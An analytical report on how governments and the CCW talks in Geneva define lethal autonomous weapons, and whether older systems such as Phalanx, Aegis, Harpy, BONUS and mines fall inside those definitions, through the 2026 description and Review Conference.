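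If a crew fires the same shell into a wood where tanks might be hiding, it has chosen only a place and a class of target, which makes the weapon autonomous. A harder case occurred in April 2003 near Kirkuk in Iraq, when an American air controller requested 16 CBU-105s, carrying 640 Skeets in total, against armoured vehicles, artillery, trucks and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. The controller knew that an enemy force was there, so it could count as a specific group. But one could also say that the controller had chosen a ridge and left the sensors to find whatever was on it. The directive does not specify how large or scattered a group may be.

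The directive also excludes "unguided munitions". Jenzen-Jones describes the SMArt and BONUS shells as unguided, and their submunitions do not steer towards a target, so a literal reading would put both shells outside the directive. It would also exclude the CBU-97 but not the CBU-105, even though the CBU-105's guidance kit only improves the bomb's accuracy and the Skeets in both bombs search in the same way. The drafters probably did not intend that result, and may have been thinking of bombs and shells with no target sensors.

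The Pentagon presumably treats BONUS as either semi-autonomous or unguided, unless it fielded the shell before the directive existed. The United States has bought BONUS, most recently in 2020, and a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. If the Pentagon had classed BONUS as autonomous, the shell would probably have needed that review, because the exemptions for supervised defences do not cover submunitions that nobody can call off.

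## National definitions that no existing weapon meets

Several governments define an autonomous weapon by a quality that nothing in their arsenals has, such as the ability to understand a commander's intentions or teach itself new behaviour. They call any weapon without that quality "automated" or "automatic", so rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to it. Their older autonomous weapons have therefore needed no exemption, whereas the cluster munitions treaty exempts SMArt and BONUS by listing features that an inspector can check.

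### Britain's "higher-level intent"

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a note on unmanned aircraft, describes an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules in response to its sensors, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict the result. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and what it perceives to choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight, though people may still be watching. For example, an order to keep a harbour open would be higher-level intent, whereas an order to fire at anything that approaches faster than a set speed is a rule.

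The note's commentary makes the test even stricter. Autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware" and must understand a situation as well as a human does. A machine that follows very complex rules may look autonomous, but without that understanding it is only automated. The UK Ministry of Defence concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development anywhere qualified as autonomous.

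The note departs from its own definition in a later chapter on ethics, which refers to "autonomous weapon systems such as C-RAM", a land-based version of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. "Autonomous" apparently has its ordinary sense there.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, which replaced the note in 2017, kept the definition. This time the ministry listed Phalanx and C-RAM as automated. It also wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were not likely to for many years, "if at all", and that Britain did not intend to develop them.

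### China's five characteristics

China published its test in a position paper in April 2018. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, quoted the paper's five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon and called the definition very narrow:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
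- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The third and fourth characteristics are defects that few armed forces would want in a weapon. China said in the same year that it would support a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but under this definition the ban would not have required it to give up anything.

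Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) instead used the five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and proposed that states prohibit them. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they stay under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they can comply with the laws of war. Each state would choose its own measures to regulate these weapons.

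Under the new scheme, a weapon can be autonomous and still acceptable, which the 2018 definition did not allow. But some weapons fit neither of the scheme's two categories. The paper recommends a ban on weapons with all five characteristics, so a weapon that nobody can recall would fall outside the ban if it does not learn. It would not be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The paper calls for more specific criteria for autonomy and learning, which might close some of the gap.

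China repeated the two categories in May 2024 and argued that states must agree on a definition before they negotiate controls. China's *Working paper* (2025), from November of that year, supports more talks in the CCW and does not restate a definition.

### France, Germany and Russia

In 2016 France described lethal autonomous weapons as having no link of communication or control with the military chain of command, and said that none existed. By May 2024 it had divided them into two categories, according to its statement in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a United Nations report of governments' views. France would prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons, which operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would regulate "partially" autonomous weapons, to which commanders can assign identification, target selection and engagement within a set framework.

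Phalanx in automatic mode seems to fit the second description. If France accepts that reading, its high threshold no longer keeps existing weapons out of the rules and only determines which weapons states should ban. But France also wants the future instrument to exclude any weapon that does not meet the definition, so a government could still argue that a weapon is too simple for either category.

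Germany's definition, from the same month, shares the French condition about human control and the chain of command. It also requires that the weapon allow no further human intervention and be able to set its own objectives, or change its programme or mission, without human validation.

Germany also told the United Nations that the air defence system Patriot "can and must" be able to run in an automatic mode, and that this poses no legal or ethical challenges. Germany calls Patriot automatic because its algorithms for detecting and engaging targets are deterministic, whereas those of autonomous weapons rely on probability. According to the UN report, several states made a similar argument for air and missile defences. The CCW GGE on LAWS may yet accept such an argument, since its joint draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), still mentions "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

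The German distinction is weaker than it sounds. A deterministic program always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. Patriot's software misclassified two friendly jets in 2003, and three airmen died. Determinism also doesn't separate old software from new, because once engineers have trained a neural network and fixed its internal numbers, they can run it so that the same image always produces the same score. Unlike with older software, though, they can't read the rules and work out in advance how it will treat an image it has never seen. Germany may have meant that kind of predictability, but its definition tests for determinism.

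Russia excludes weapons more directly. In May 2024 it proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous uncrewed weapons, "other than ammunition", that carry out missions "without any operator involvement". "Ammunition" probably includes loitering munitions, in which case the definition excludes Harpy and Russia's own Lancet and KUB, whatever software they use. It would probably exclude mines too.

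Russia added that "existing highly automated military systems" should not be put in a special category that needs urgent restrictions. This resembles grandfathering, but Russia gave no cut-off date, so "existing" could mean whatever is in service when a treaty takes effect. Russia saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions on any lethal autonomous weapon.

### Three weapons and two tests

A crew sends a hypothetical new attack drone to search 20 square kilometres of countryside for armoured vehicles, using a neural network that engineers trained on photographs and then froze. If the enemy jams its radio link, the drone keeps searching, picks a vehicle and dives on it. The American definition covers this drone, Phalanx and Harpy, because each can select and engage targets once someone has activated it. The older British and Chinese tests give different results.

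| Weapon | British test (2011 and 2017) | China's five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Automated, because it follows fixed rules | Has one (lethality) |
| Harpy, basic version | Automated, because it compares signals with a stored list | Arguably has three (lethality, no human control, no way to stop it) |
| Imaginary drone, radio jammed | Not autonomous, but arguably not automated either | Arguably has the same three |

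Phalanx clearly meets neither definition, because its crew can stop it from firing and it shoots only at objects that pass its checks.

British doctrine would have excluded Harpy on two grounds. Harpy follows rules, and it would not have counted as an unmanned aircraft because its main purpose is to deliver a warhead and it is not meant to come back. The test set by China, one of Harpy's users, also excludes it, because it attacks only certain radars and does not learn. The basic Harpy fits neither category in the 2022 scheme, since its crew does not control it after launch.

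The imaginary drone is just the kind of weapon that worries people, but a high threshold for autonomy excludes it. It does not understand why its commander wants the vehicles destroyed, so it fails the British test for autonomy. It also fits the British description of an automated system badly, because knowing how the network works does not make its output predictable. The doctrine had no third category, so officials would probably have called the drone automated.

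Under the Chinese test, the drone's maker could even let it learn in flight. The drone would then have four of the five characteristics, but would still fall outside the definition if it attacked only armoured vehicles.

A drone directed by a general-purpose AI model would be harder to classify. Such models can take a broad instruction and work out the steps themselves, which is much of what "higher-level intent" seems to require. Philosophers disagree about whether the models understand the instruction, and the British doctrine gave no way to measure understanding. The definition once seemed well beyond any weapon, but it might turn out that nobody can tell whether a weapon meets it.

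### Why a government might want a high line

There are practical reasons for these definitions to exclude existing weapons, even if they also serve as loopholes. A rule covering every weapon that can select and engage targets would apply to many countries' air defences. A ban that broad would leave ships exposed to missiles too fast for a gunner to react to, and the states that own those defences would never agree to it.

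China also argues that observing, deciding and acting are separate steps in an attack, and that a weapon that automates some of them does not necessarily cause indiscriminate harm. It concludes that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defences for little humanitarian gain.

The distinction between automated and autonomous also matters in practice, because a commander who knows the rules a weapon follows can judge when it is safe to switch on. The UK Ministry of Defence argued that speed can even make it easier to show that Phalanx complies with the law, if there is clearly no time for a person to respond to incoming fire. Phalanx's automatic modes work only within very limited parameters set by a person. None of this would hold for a machine that interpreted general orders in its own way.

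A ban on a weapon that nobody owns can also be useful, because states give up weapons more easily before they have paid for them. China's model for such a ban is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before armies had put these weapons into wide use.

The comparison with blinding lasers is limited, because engineers could have built those lasers and some armies were interested in them. Armies have no obvious reason to want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of target. A ban would have some value as a safeguard against such a terrible weapon, but it would not change what any defence ministry plans to buy.

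### "Fantastical" lines

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons control, has criticised both the British and the French definitions. Its paper *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* welcomes the British promise not to develop autonomous weapons but argues that the "narrow and futuristic" definition seriously undermines it. Under such a definition, a government can keep its promise while giving its real weapons as much freedom to choose targets as it likes.

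The French version drew harsher criticism. *Taking on the War-Builders* (Acheson, 2023), a report on that March's Geneva talks, quotes Article 36 as calling it a "fantastical and unhelpful basis for boundary definition". Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament work of a women's peace organisation, explains that no weapon operates completely outside a chain of command, because people in one develop, deploy and use every weapon. The only exception might be a weapon that other machines built and launched.

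There are two possible replies. First, France can answer that the phrase describes what a weapon does after launch. The German wording makes this clearer, since it is easy to imagine a machine that an officer launches but that then rewrites its own mission without anyone's approval. Second, France now wants to regulate partially autonomous weapons as well, so an almost empty top category does less harm than it did when the definition covered nothing else. The strength of this second reply depends on how strict the regulations turn out to be.

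Acheson reports that Russia used existing weapons to defend new ones at the same meeting. Russia suggested prohibiting only weapons that could never be used lawfully. It argued that because many highly autonomous weapons are already in use, all such weapons might be lawful in some circumstances. Acheson calls Russia's test an impossibly high standard. The argument also relies too heavily on the older weapons, because decades of shooting at missiles over the sea provide little evidence about whether a drone could lawfully hunt people in a town.

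### The American objection

The United States dislikes high thresholds for a different reason. It objects to tests of how intelligent a machine is, even though it opposes a treaty ban as firmly as Russia does.

The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) argued that the Geneva group needed only a general understanding of the weapons' characteristics, not a specific working definition. It argued that defining the machine's sophistication would draw attention away from the legally important questions of how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. The paper compares software to a rocket engine. The law of war applies the same way whether the engine burns solid or liquid fuel, and should apply the same way whatever type of algorithm picks the target.

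In 2024 the United States quoted this passage again and added that advances in the field may make technical criteria obsolete. It conceded that the lack of agreement on which weapons the talks were about had led states to seek different outcomes. It also worried that restrictions on new weapons would favour old "dumb" ones that may be more dangerous to civilians. That would be a real drawback of any rule that burdens only new technology.

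The point about obsolescence is hard to answer, because "higher-level intent" was meant to describe the distant future and became uncertain within about a decade. The rocket engine comparison is less persuasive. Engineers can calculate how either fuel will push a rocket, but the type of algorithm affects how well anyone can foresee what a weapon will hit, and a commander has to foresee that to use it lawfully. This is clearest for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests, because the weapon in the field then differs somewhat from the version that passed.

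The narrow definitions deal with learning and adaptation better than the broad ones. By 2022, ten states, the ICRC and NATO had between them produced at least twelve official definitions of autonomous weapons or systems. The recurring themes were autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of the weapon. Yet only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning or adapting, while the American and ICRC definitions, which cover far more weapons, did not.

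The twelve definitions also differ on whether autonomy means that a machine can act without people or that people cannot control it. Germany's covered only weapons that exclude humans from the decision completely, and France's only those with no link to humans at all. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Much of the dispute about older weapons comes from this difference, because Phalanx can act alone but its crew can also stop it. A definition that requires that people have no control will leave out any weapon with an off switch, even if operators rarely have time to use it.

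One possible compromise is to define autonomous weapons broadly but require more testing for the more sophisticated ones. Phalanx would then count as an autonomous weapon but need little testing, while a drone that learns would need much more. The two-tier proposals would work roughly this way if states agreed to put existing weapons in the lower tier instead of outside both.

### How Britain changed its test

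Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has argued that the choice of words in this debate has practical effects. Britain's pledge is a good example. The 2017 doctrine warned that its definitions mattered because they "are tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons", so changing the definition would change what the government had promised.

In 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticised Britain's definition as out of step with those of its allies. The same year the UK Ministry of Defence conceded, in a paper on human-machine teams, that there is no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy. It later withdrew the 2017 doctrine and replaced it with a general publication on air power.

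In 2022, the government set a new test in an annex to its policy on military AI. According to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, the government now considered it unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The test now depended on what people did rather than on what the machine understood. The charity welcomed the end of what it called a "sci-fi-esque" framing.

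The older idea survived elsewhere in government. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that the ministry's research laboratory called a system autonomous if it used AI to decide for itself what to do. Such a system can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for. This standard is less demanding than self-awareness, and the imaginary drone might meet it, but Phalanx and Harpy would not.

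At the Geneva talks in 2023, Britain argued against definitions altogether. The United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS* warned that definitions risk "drawing arbitrary lines" and said the group's conclusions should not rest on qualities that technology will outpace "before the ink is dry". This criticism was close to the American objection, and could fairly have been made of Britain's own earlier doctrine. Britain preferred to ask which characteristics of a weapon make it easier or harder to use lawfully.

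Tom Watts, who had studied air defences and loitering munitions with Ingvild Bode, gave evidence that year to another House of Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, he said that any future definition should leave out "higher level intent", because the phrase set a very high and possibly unattainable bar and differed from what many other states used. He proposed to cover any weapon that, once activated, can identify, track and strike targets matching a profile specified in advance, within limits that people have set. Phalanx, Harpy and the imaginary drone would all meet this definition.

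In December 2023 the committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition. The government declined in February 2024, partly because it thought a narrow definition could soon become outdated.

Three months later, though, Britain gave the United Nations something close to a definition. It repeated that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and had no intention of developing them. It said the term meant weapons operating "without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility and accountability". This changed the meaning of the pledge, although its wording was almost the same as in 2017.

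The new test is better in one way, because a simple weapon can now fail it. If a crew left Phalanx unattended in automatic mode beside a busy airport, its involvement would not suit the context. But the government did not say how much involvement each context requires, so it can decide that all its own weapons pass. The second half of the test excludes nothing. In the same statement, Britain insisted that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine, whatever its level of autonomy, which would mean that no weapon can operate outside human responsibility.

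## How the CCW talks handled existing weapons, 2014 to 2026

A government can define autonomous weapons as it likes in its own doctrine, but the parties to the CCW talks in Geneva had to agree on one description by consensus. For more than a decade they disagreed about whether the talks should cover weapons already in service. In September 2026 they adopted a description that seems to cover most of those weapons, but it has no legal force and states can still argue for exceptions.

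### "Emerging technologies"

In 2013 the parties called an informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the areas of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Digital Watch. The experts first met in 2014. The GGE, which later replaced these meetings, has nearly the same phrase in its full name.

The phrase "emerging technologies" might limit the talks to weapons built on new technology. But "emerging" describes the technologies, not the weapons, so the talks could also cover old weapons that new technology is changing. Most delegates seem to have started from the first reading. The Netherlands, which later chaired the group, recalled in its briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, "We started by addressing this topic as a concern of the future."

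The disagreement surfaced at the group's first session, in November 2017. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) reports that France and Italy considered autonomous weapons a matter of future technology only, while Egypt said that existing systems could count too. Under the French and Italian view, a ban would not have affected any weapon in service, so nobody had to exempt Phalanx or Harpy, whereas Egypt's view would have required states to decide which of their weapons were acceptable.

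These views matched what each country wanted from the talks. Egypt supported a ban, and a moratorium on development in the meantime. France thought a ban was premature and, with Germany, proposed a political declaration. Israel opposed a ban and cited the weapons' "futuristic nature" as a reason to move slowly, although an Israeli company had developed Harpy in the 1980s. Norway provisionally described an autonomous weapon as one that can search for, identify and engage targets "using lethal force without human intervention", but the words "identify" and "lethal" both caused problems later.

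The group never settled what "emerging" meant. In 2023 the parties gave it the more practical job of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, wrote a draft of these elements, known as the rolling text, and revised it after each round of talks. Delegates then argued less about the mandate and more about the draft's description of LAWS, which they called a "characterization" to avoid committing to a definition.

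By December 2025, the draft description of LAWS did not mention emerging technology or set a cut-off date. A separate paragraph recommended legal reviews of modifications to "existing LAWS". That wording suggests the drafters thought some LAWS already existed, though "existing" might only mean whatever LAWS a state owns when it modifies them.

### The wording that could exclude older weapons

The December 2025 draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in these tasks. Governments could try to exclude particular weapons through four parts of the draft.

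The word "lethal" comes from the mandate for the talks. Phalanx is built to shoot at missiles and Harpy to dive on radars, so a government could argue that both attack objects and are not lethal weapons in the relevant sense. In August 2026 the United States still wanted the definition to include lethality, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence, since lethality was an important part of the mandate.

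France replied that the laws of war do not define lethality. Panama added that they protect civilians from injury as well as death, and also protect civilian objects. Opponents had made a related point in September 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks. They argued that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon, since the same drone may kill a driver or wreck an empty truck.

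The chair's compromise kept "lethal" in the name but added that a LAWS still fits the description even if it can be used without killing, for instance to destroy objects. This clearly covers a drone that can attack people but is attacking a bridge. It is less clear whether it covers a gun that normally fires only at missiles, because the clause is about weapons that already count as LAWS.

India, Japan and Singapore had wanted the word "identify" in the text to exclude guided missiles. It could exclude much more if identifying a target means working out what an object is. Phalanx measures how an object moves but does not determine whether it is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and a pressure plate detects only pressure. On an even stricter reading, a weapon would have to set its own target profile, which almost no weapon in service does.

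In August 2026, South Africa proposed that the definition of a LAWS require the ability to "positively identify" a target, hoping to make identification more reliable and help with accountability. This would be a sensible requirement for weapons to meet, but putting it in the definition would have had the opposite effect, because a weapon that could not positively identify anything would have escaped the rules. The final description does not include "positively".

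Under the December draft, a weapon could still count as a LAWS even if a human operator had set its target parameters. This ruled out the strictest reading of "identify", which would have excluded such weapons. Harpy's crew loads a list of radar frequencies and an Aegis crew writes doctrine statements, but in both cases the machine picks the individual target.

By August 2026 the draft also had a sentence excluding systems when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the "specific target" or group of targets. The chair suggested adding "specific" before "group" as well. The exclusion is very close to the American distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it leaves out most homing missiles. Italy endorsed it because it limited a future instrument to cases in which people do not choose the target. Turkey would discuss changes to the paragraph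 only if the exclusion was kept in full.

Ireland called the sentence a loophole. It argued that an operator may know exactly which vehicles are on a road at launch, but that this knowledge becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon flies. Brazil had proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, Germany thought this might answer the worry that the sentence excluded too many "fire-and-forget" weapons, which need no guidance from the launcher after firing.

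States also disagreed about word order. Bangladesh, Colombia and Panama preferred "group of specific targets", which would require a person to have determined each target in the group. The chair kept "specific group of targets", reasoning that the other wording would treat the members as individual targets and make it unnecessary to mention a group. The difference matters for a weapon such as BONUS, because an artillery observer may see a column of ten tanks without caring which two the submunitions hit.

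The last clause of the December description allowed for later changes, including the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", but did not itself exclude anything. Air and missile defences were obvious candidates for exclusion, since several states had already argued that they were automatic, not autonomous. In August 2026 Italy wanted to leave any exclusion of specific weapons to later negotiations.

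Postponing the exclusions made it easier to agree on the rest of the text. It also let a government accept the description while expecting its own weapon to be excluded later. Because the forum works by consensus, any party can block a treaty that doesn't exclude its weapon.

### The five classes under the December 2025 text

The results below follow from the draft's wording, not from decisions by the group, and the reserved exclusion could change any of them.

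| Weapon | Inside the description? | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Mine with a pressure plate | Unclear | "Identify" and "select", because the plate only responds to weight |
| Mine that compares sound or vibration with stored signatures | Yes | Little, unless "identify" requires more than a match |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Probably | "Lethal", because it mostly fires at missiles, and "identify", because it checks only how an object moves |
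| Aegis in Auto-Special mode | Yes | Little, because its missiles can destroy crewed aircraft and doctrine statements only set parameters |
| Harpy | Yes | "Lethal", if a radar counts only as an object and not as a place where people work |
| BONUS fired into a wood where tanks may be hiding | Yes | Little, because the crew has chosen only an area and a type of target |
| BONUS fired at a column that an observer has seen | Unclear | Whether the observer has selected the targets or only set parameters |

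The sentence on specific targets would exclude the shell in the case described in the last row, but not Harpy, whose crew chooses only a class of target.

Mines might also come under two sets of rules, because the CCW already has a protocol on them and the December draft contained no exception for weapons that another treaty regulates.

### Broad description or narrow description

In 2017 France wanted to discuss only future technology, but in August 2026 it supported a description that was broad, technology-neutral and able to evolve. It explained that the description only determines which weapons an instrument covers, and that other paragraphs determine what states may do with them.

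The December draft prohibited LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, and the use of any LAWS whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other LAWS, it recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It also recommended that people be able to deactivate a LAWS in time, or that it have a mechanism such as self-destruction.

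Being covered by these measures would have affected different weapons very differently. It might have changed little for Phalanx, which would have met the measures easily because its crew can stop it, its range is short, and it is meant to shoot at incoming missiles. It was less clear whether Harpy's search time and search area would have been acceptable, but the draft did not obviously ban it. A simple mine with no self-destruct mechanism would have met the measures least well.

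Germany also wanted the description to be "broader rather than too narrow". Ireland thought it futile to look for watertight wording before negotiations had begun. In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the description was the foundation for everything after it and must not be "weakened or reduced in scope". A broad description also makes a weapon's owner explain why the weapon deserves an exception, as the draft cluster munitions treaty did.

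A narrow description can also be reasonably defended, because a government that accepts broad coverage on the grounds that the duties are mild has no guarantee that they will stay mild. In August 2026, Turkey complained that several paragraphs in the latest draft had changed from "should" to "must". It also worried about weapons that need some autonomy to finish a mission or defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. Ukraine, which was fighting a war with such jamming, supported the draft but warned that an instrument would be effective only if states were ready to accept it.

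The cluster munitions talks are a poor guide on this last point, because the United States stayed away and could not block the result. In the CCW, states that own the weapons have a veto. If a broad description covers their air defences, they may accept only duties that those systems already meet, and those duties could be too weak for a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. Separate duties for different kinds of weapon would avoid this problem, but states would then have to agree on how to sort the weapons.

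Broad coverage still seems the better starting point, because a narrow definition hides the decision to exempt a weapon. If Phalanx is acceptable because it defends a ship against missiles under a crew's supervision, negotiators could state that reason in the instrument and then check whether a new weapon has the same features. But if the rules exclude Phalanx only because they define "identify" strictly, they might exclude a much more dangerous weapon for the same reason.

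### The description adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its mandate. The final description covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", according to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The combination must be "capable of" identifying and selecting a target and then engaging it "in a way that results in loss of life", all without an operator intervening.

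The United States and South Korea had therefore got lethality into the main sentence. But before the adoption, the chair put on record an interpretation under which that wording would exclude far fewer weapons. He said that "is capable of" applies to the whole sentence, including the manner of engagement, and that a weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

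On this interpretation, both Phalanx and Harpy are probably covered. Phalanx rounds killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima in 1989, so the gun can engage in a way that results in loss of life, even if that is not its purpose. Harpy carries a high-explosive warhead, and people operate the radars it attacks. A test based on purpose might have excluded both weapons.

The chair's interpretation is useful evidence of what the group meant, but it is not part of the description. He invited comments, and the United Nations transcript records no objection to his interpretation at that meeting. Only Turkey took the floor. It said that it would not discuss the paragraph, then stated for the record that it considered the description "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings".

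The exclusion for specific targets also remained. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people responsible for the attack have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system picks among its members, the exclusion does not apply. Harpy therefore fits the description, while BONUS does not when a crew fires it at a known column. The explanation set no limit on how long or how far a weapon may search for the chosen group, which was Ireland's concern.

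The exclusion also doesn't fit well with a description based on capability. BONUS can always pick a tank that nobody has seen, but whether the exclusion applies depends on what the crew knows in each attack. That may work for rules on use, but it works less well for testing and legal review, which have to happen before anyone knows how a crew will fire the weapon. The American test for homing missiles has the same weakness.

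The clause on future changes also survived in some form. Turkey's phrase about future understandings came from paragraph 25(c), the successor to the December clause that reserved the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Turkey did not mention types of system, but under a description that does not prejudge future understandings, a government could still propose an exclusion for air defences later. The group did not exempt any type of weapon by name or grandfather anything.

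Sari thinks that the new description may be too broad in another way. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which the United States opposed. Under that wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. The chair believed the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this because the sensor that finds the target in a modern network may change from one engagement to the next. Some equipment might then need a legal review even though it is not a weapon. For example, an old radar could become part of a LAWS because someone connected it to a new launcher.

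Delegations disagreed about how much they had achieved. Presenting the report a week later, the chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Austria replied that the outcome was well below its expectations, because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Both may be right, since most of the late cuts could have been to the duties, while the description of the weapons stayed fairly broad.

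The report is not binding. The group asked the CCW's Review Conference, which the parties hold every few years, to endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and to decide what the group should do next.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for treaty negotiations had grown by then. In September 2025, 42 countries said the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude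 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the talks overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate became weaker. A "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft mandate was still for the group to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

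The group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, states will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them, but under the consensus rule that majority could not authorise the negotiations.

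The United States favoured voluntary norms. These could use the September description without putting much pressure on governments to seek exemptions for older weapons, because a government that disliked a norm could ignore it. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and in September it again saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. If Russia's position prevails, there will be no new restrictions to exempt older weapons from. Exclusions matter most in a binding instrument, so governments that own these weapons may fight hardest over the description if a protocol starts to look likely.

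## What happens when an exempted weapon is upgraded

A weapon can keep its name for forty years while engineers replace most of its components. If a rule exempts that type of weapon, the exemption normally remains even when the sensors, software and targets have changed. Armed forces keep upgrading air defences, the most likely candidates for such an exemption in the Geneva talks.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Harpy since 1980

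The US Navy installed its first production Phalanx on the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980, to shoot down anti-ship missiles. A 1988 version, designed to deal with newer Soviet missiles, had a better radar and computer and could aim higher and fire faster. In 1999, Block 1B added a thermal camera that lets a sailor aim the gun at small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft.

In 2005 the US Army began using Phalanx guns on trailers in Iraq to protect bases from rockets and mortar shells. At sea, rounds that miss fall into the water, but in Baghdad they would have fallen on people, so the land version fires shells that self-destruct in the air. The Navy also has SeaRAM, which keeps the Phalanx mount and radars but replaces the gun with an eleven-missile launcher. Whether that makes it an upgraded Phalanx or a new weapon is largely a matter of naming.

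Aegis, which can fire by itself in its Auto-Special mode, entered service in 1983 on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga. The Navy calls each major release of its software and equipment a baseline. The early baselines defended against aircraft and anti-ship missiles. In February 2008 the crew of USS Lake Erie used a specially modified version to destroy a failing American satellite. Baseline 9, which ships began to receive in the 2010s, lets one ship fight ballistic missiles and cruise missiles at the same time. The ship can also shoot at targets beyond its own radar's horizon, using data from other ships or aircraft. Since 2016 Aegis has also operated on land, at a base in Romania that protects NATO countries from ballistic missiles. Baseline 10, with a new radar, arrived on a destroyer in 2023. Public descriptions of these releases cover the system's reach in detail but include little about how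 each one changed Auto-Special.

Israel Aerospace Industries publicly showed Harop, its successor to Harpy, in 2009. Harop has a camera and a video link, so an operator can watch the picture, pick the target and call off the dive. If Harop works only in this way, the redesign increased human control and the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American test. Some descriptions say it can also home in on radars without an operator, and that mode alone would make it autonomous.

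More human control did not make Harop safer for people on the ground. Harpy attacks only things that emit radar signals, while Harop's operator can choose anything the camera can see. In April 2016 an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian volunteers in Nagorno-Karabakh and reportedly killed seven people. In the Phalanx boat mode, a person also picks the target, but the gun can now hit more kinds of targets. Both changes would count as harmless under a rule based only on who picks the target.

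### When the Pentagon requires a new review

Under the US Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the rules for an upgraded autonomous weapon depend on whether senior officials have already approved an earlier version. If they have, the new version needs another senior review when its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from the old ones and the difference puts the weapon outside "the scope of what was previously approved".

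The wording of the first approval therefore matters a great deal. An approval to attack armoured vehicles would leave more room for upgrades than one limited to a single model of tank in open desert. The Pentagon does not publish its approvals, so outsiders cannot tell how broad they are.

If senior officials have never approved a weapon, a modified version of it needs their review unless its intended use fits one of the exemptions. The same applies to an upgrade that makes a weapon autonomous for the first time. A homing missile with new software that lets it choose which radars to attack would need review as though it were a new design.

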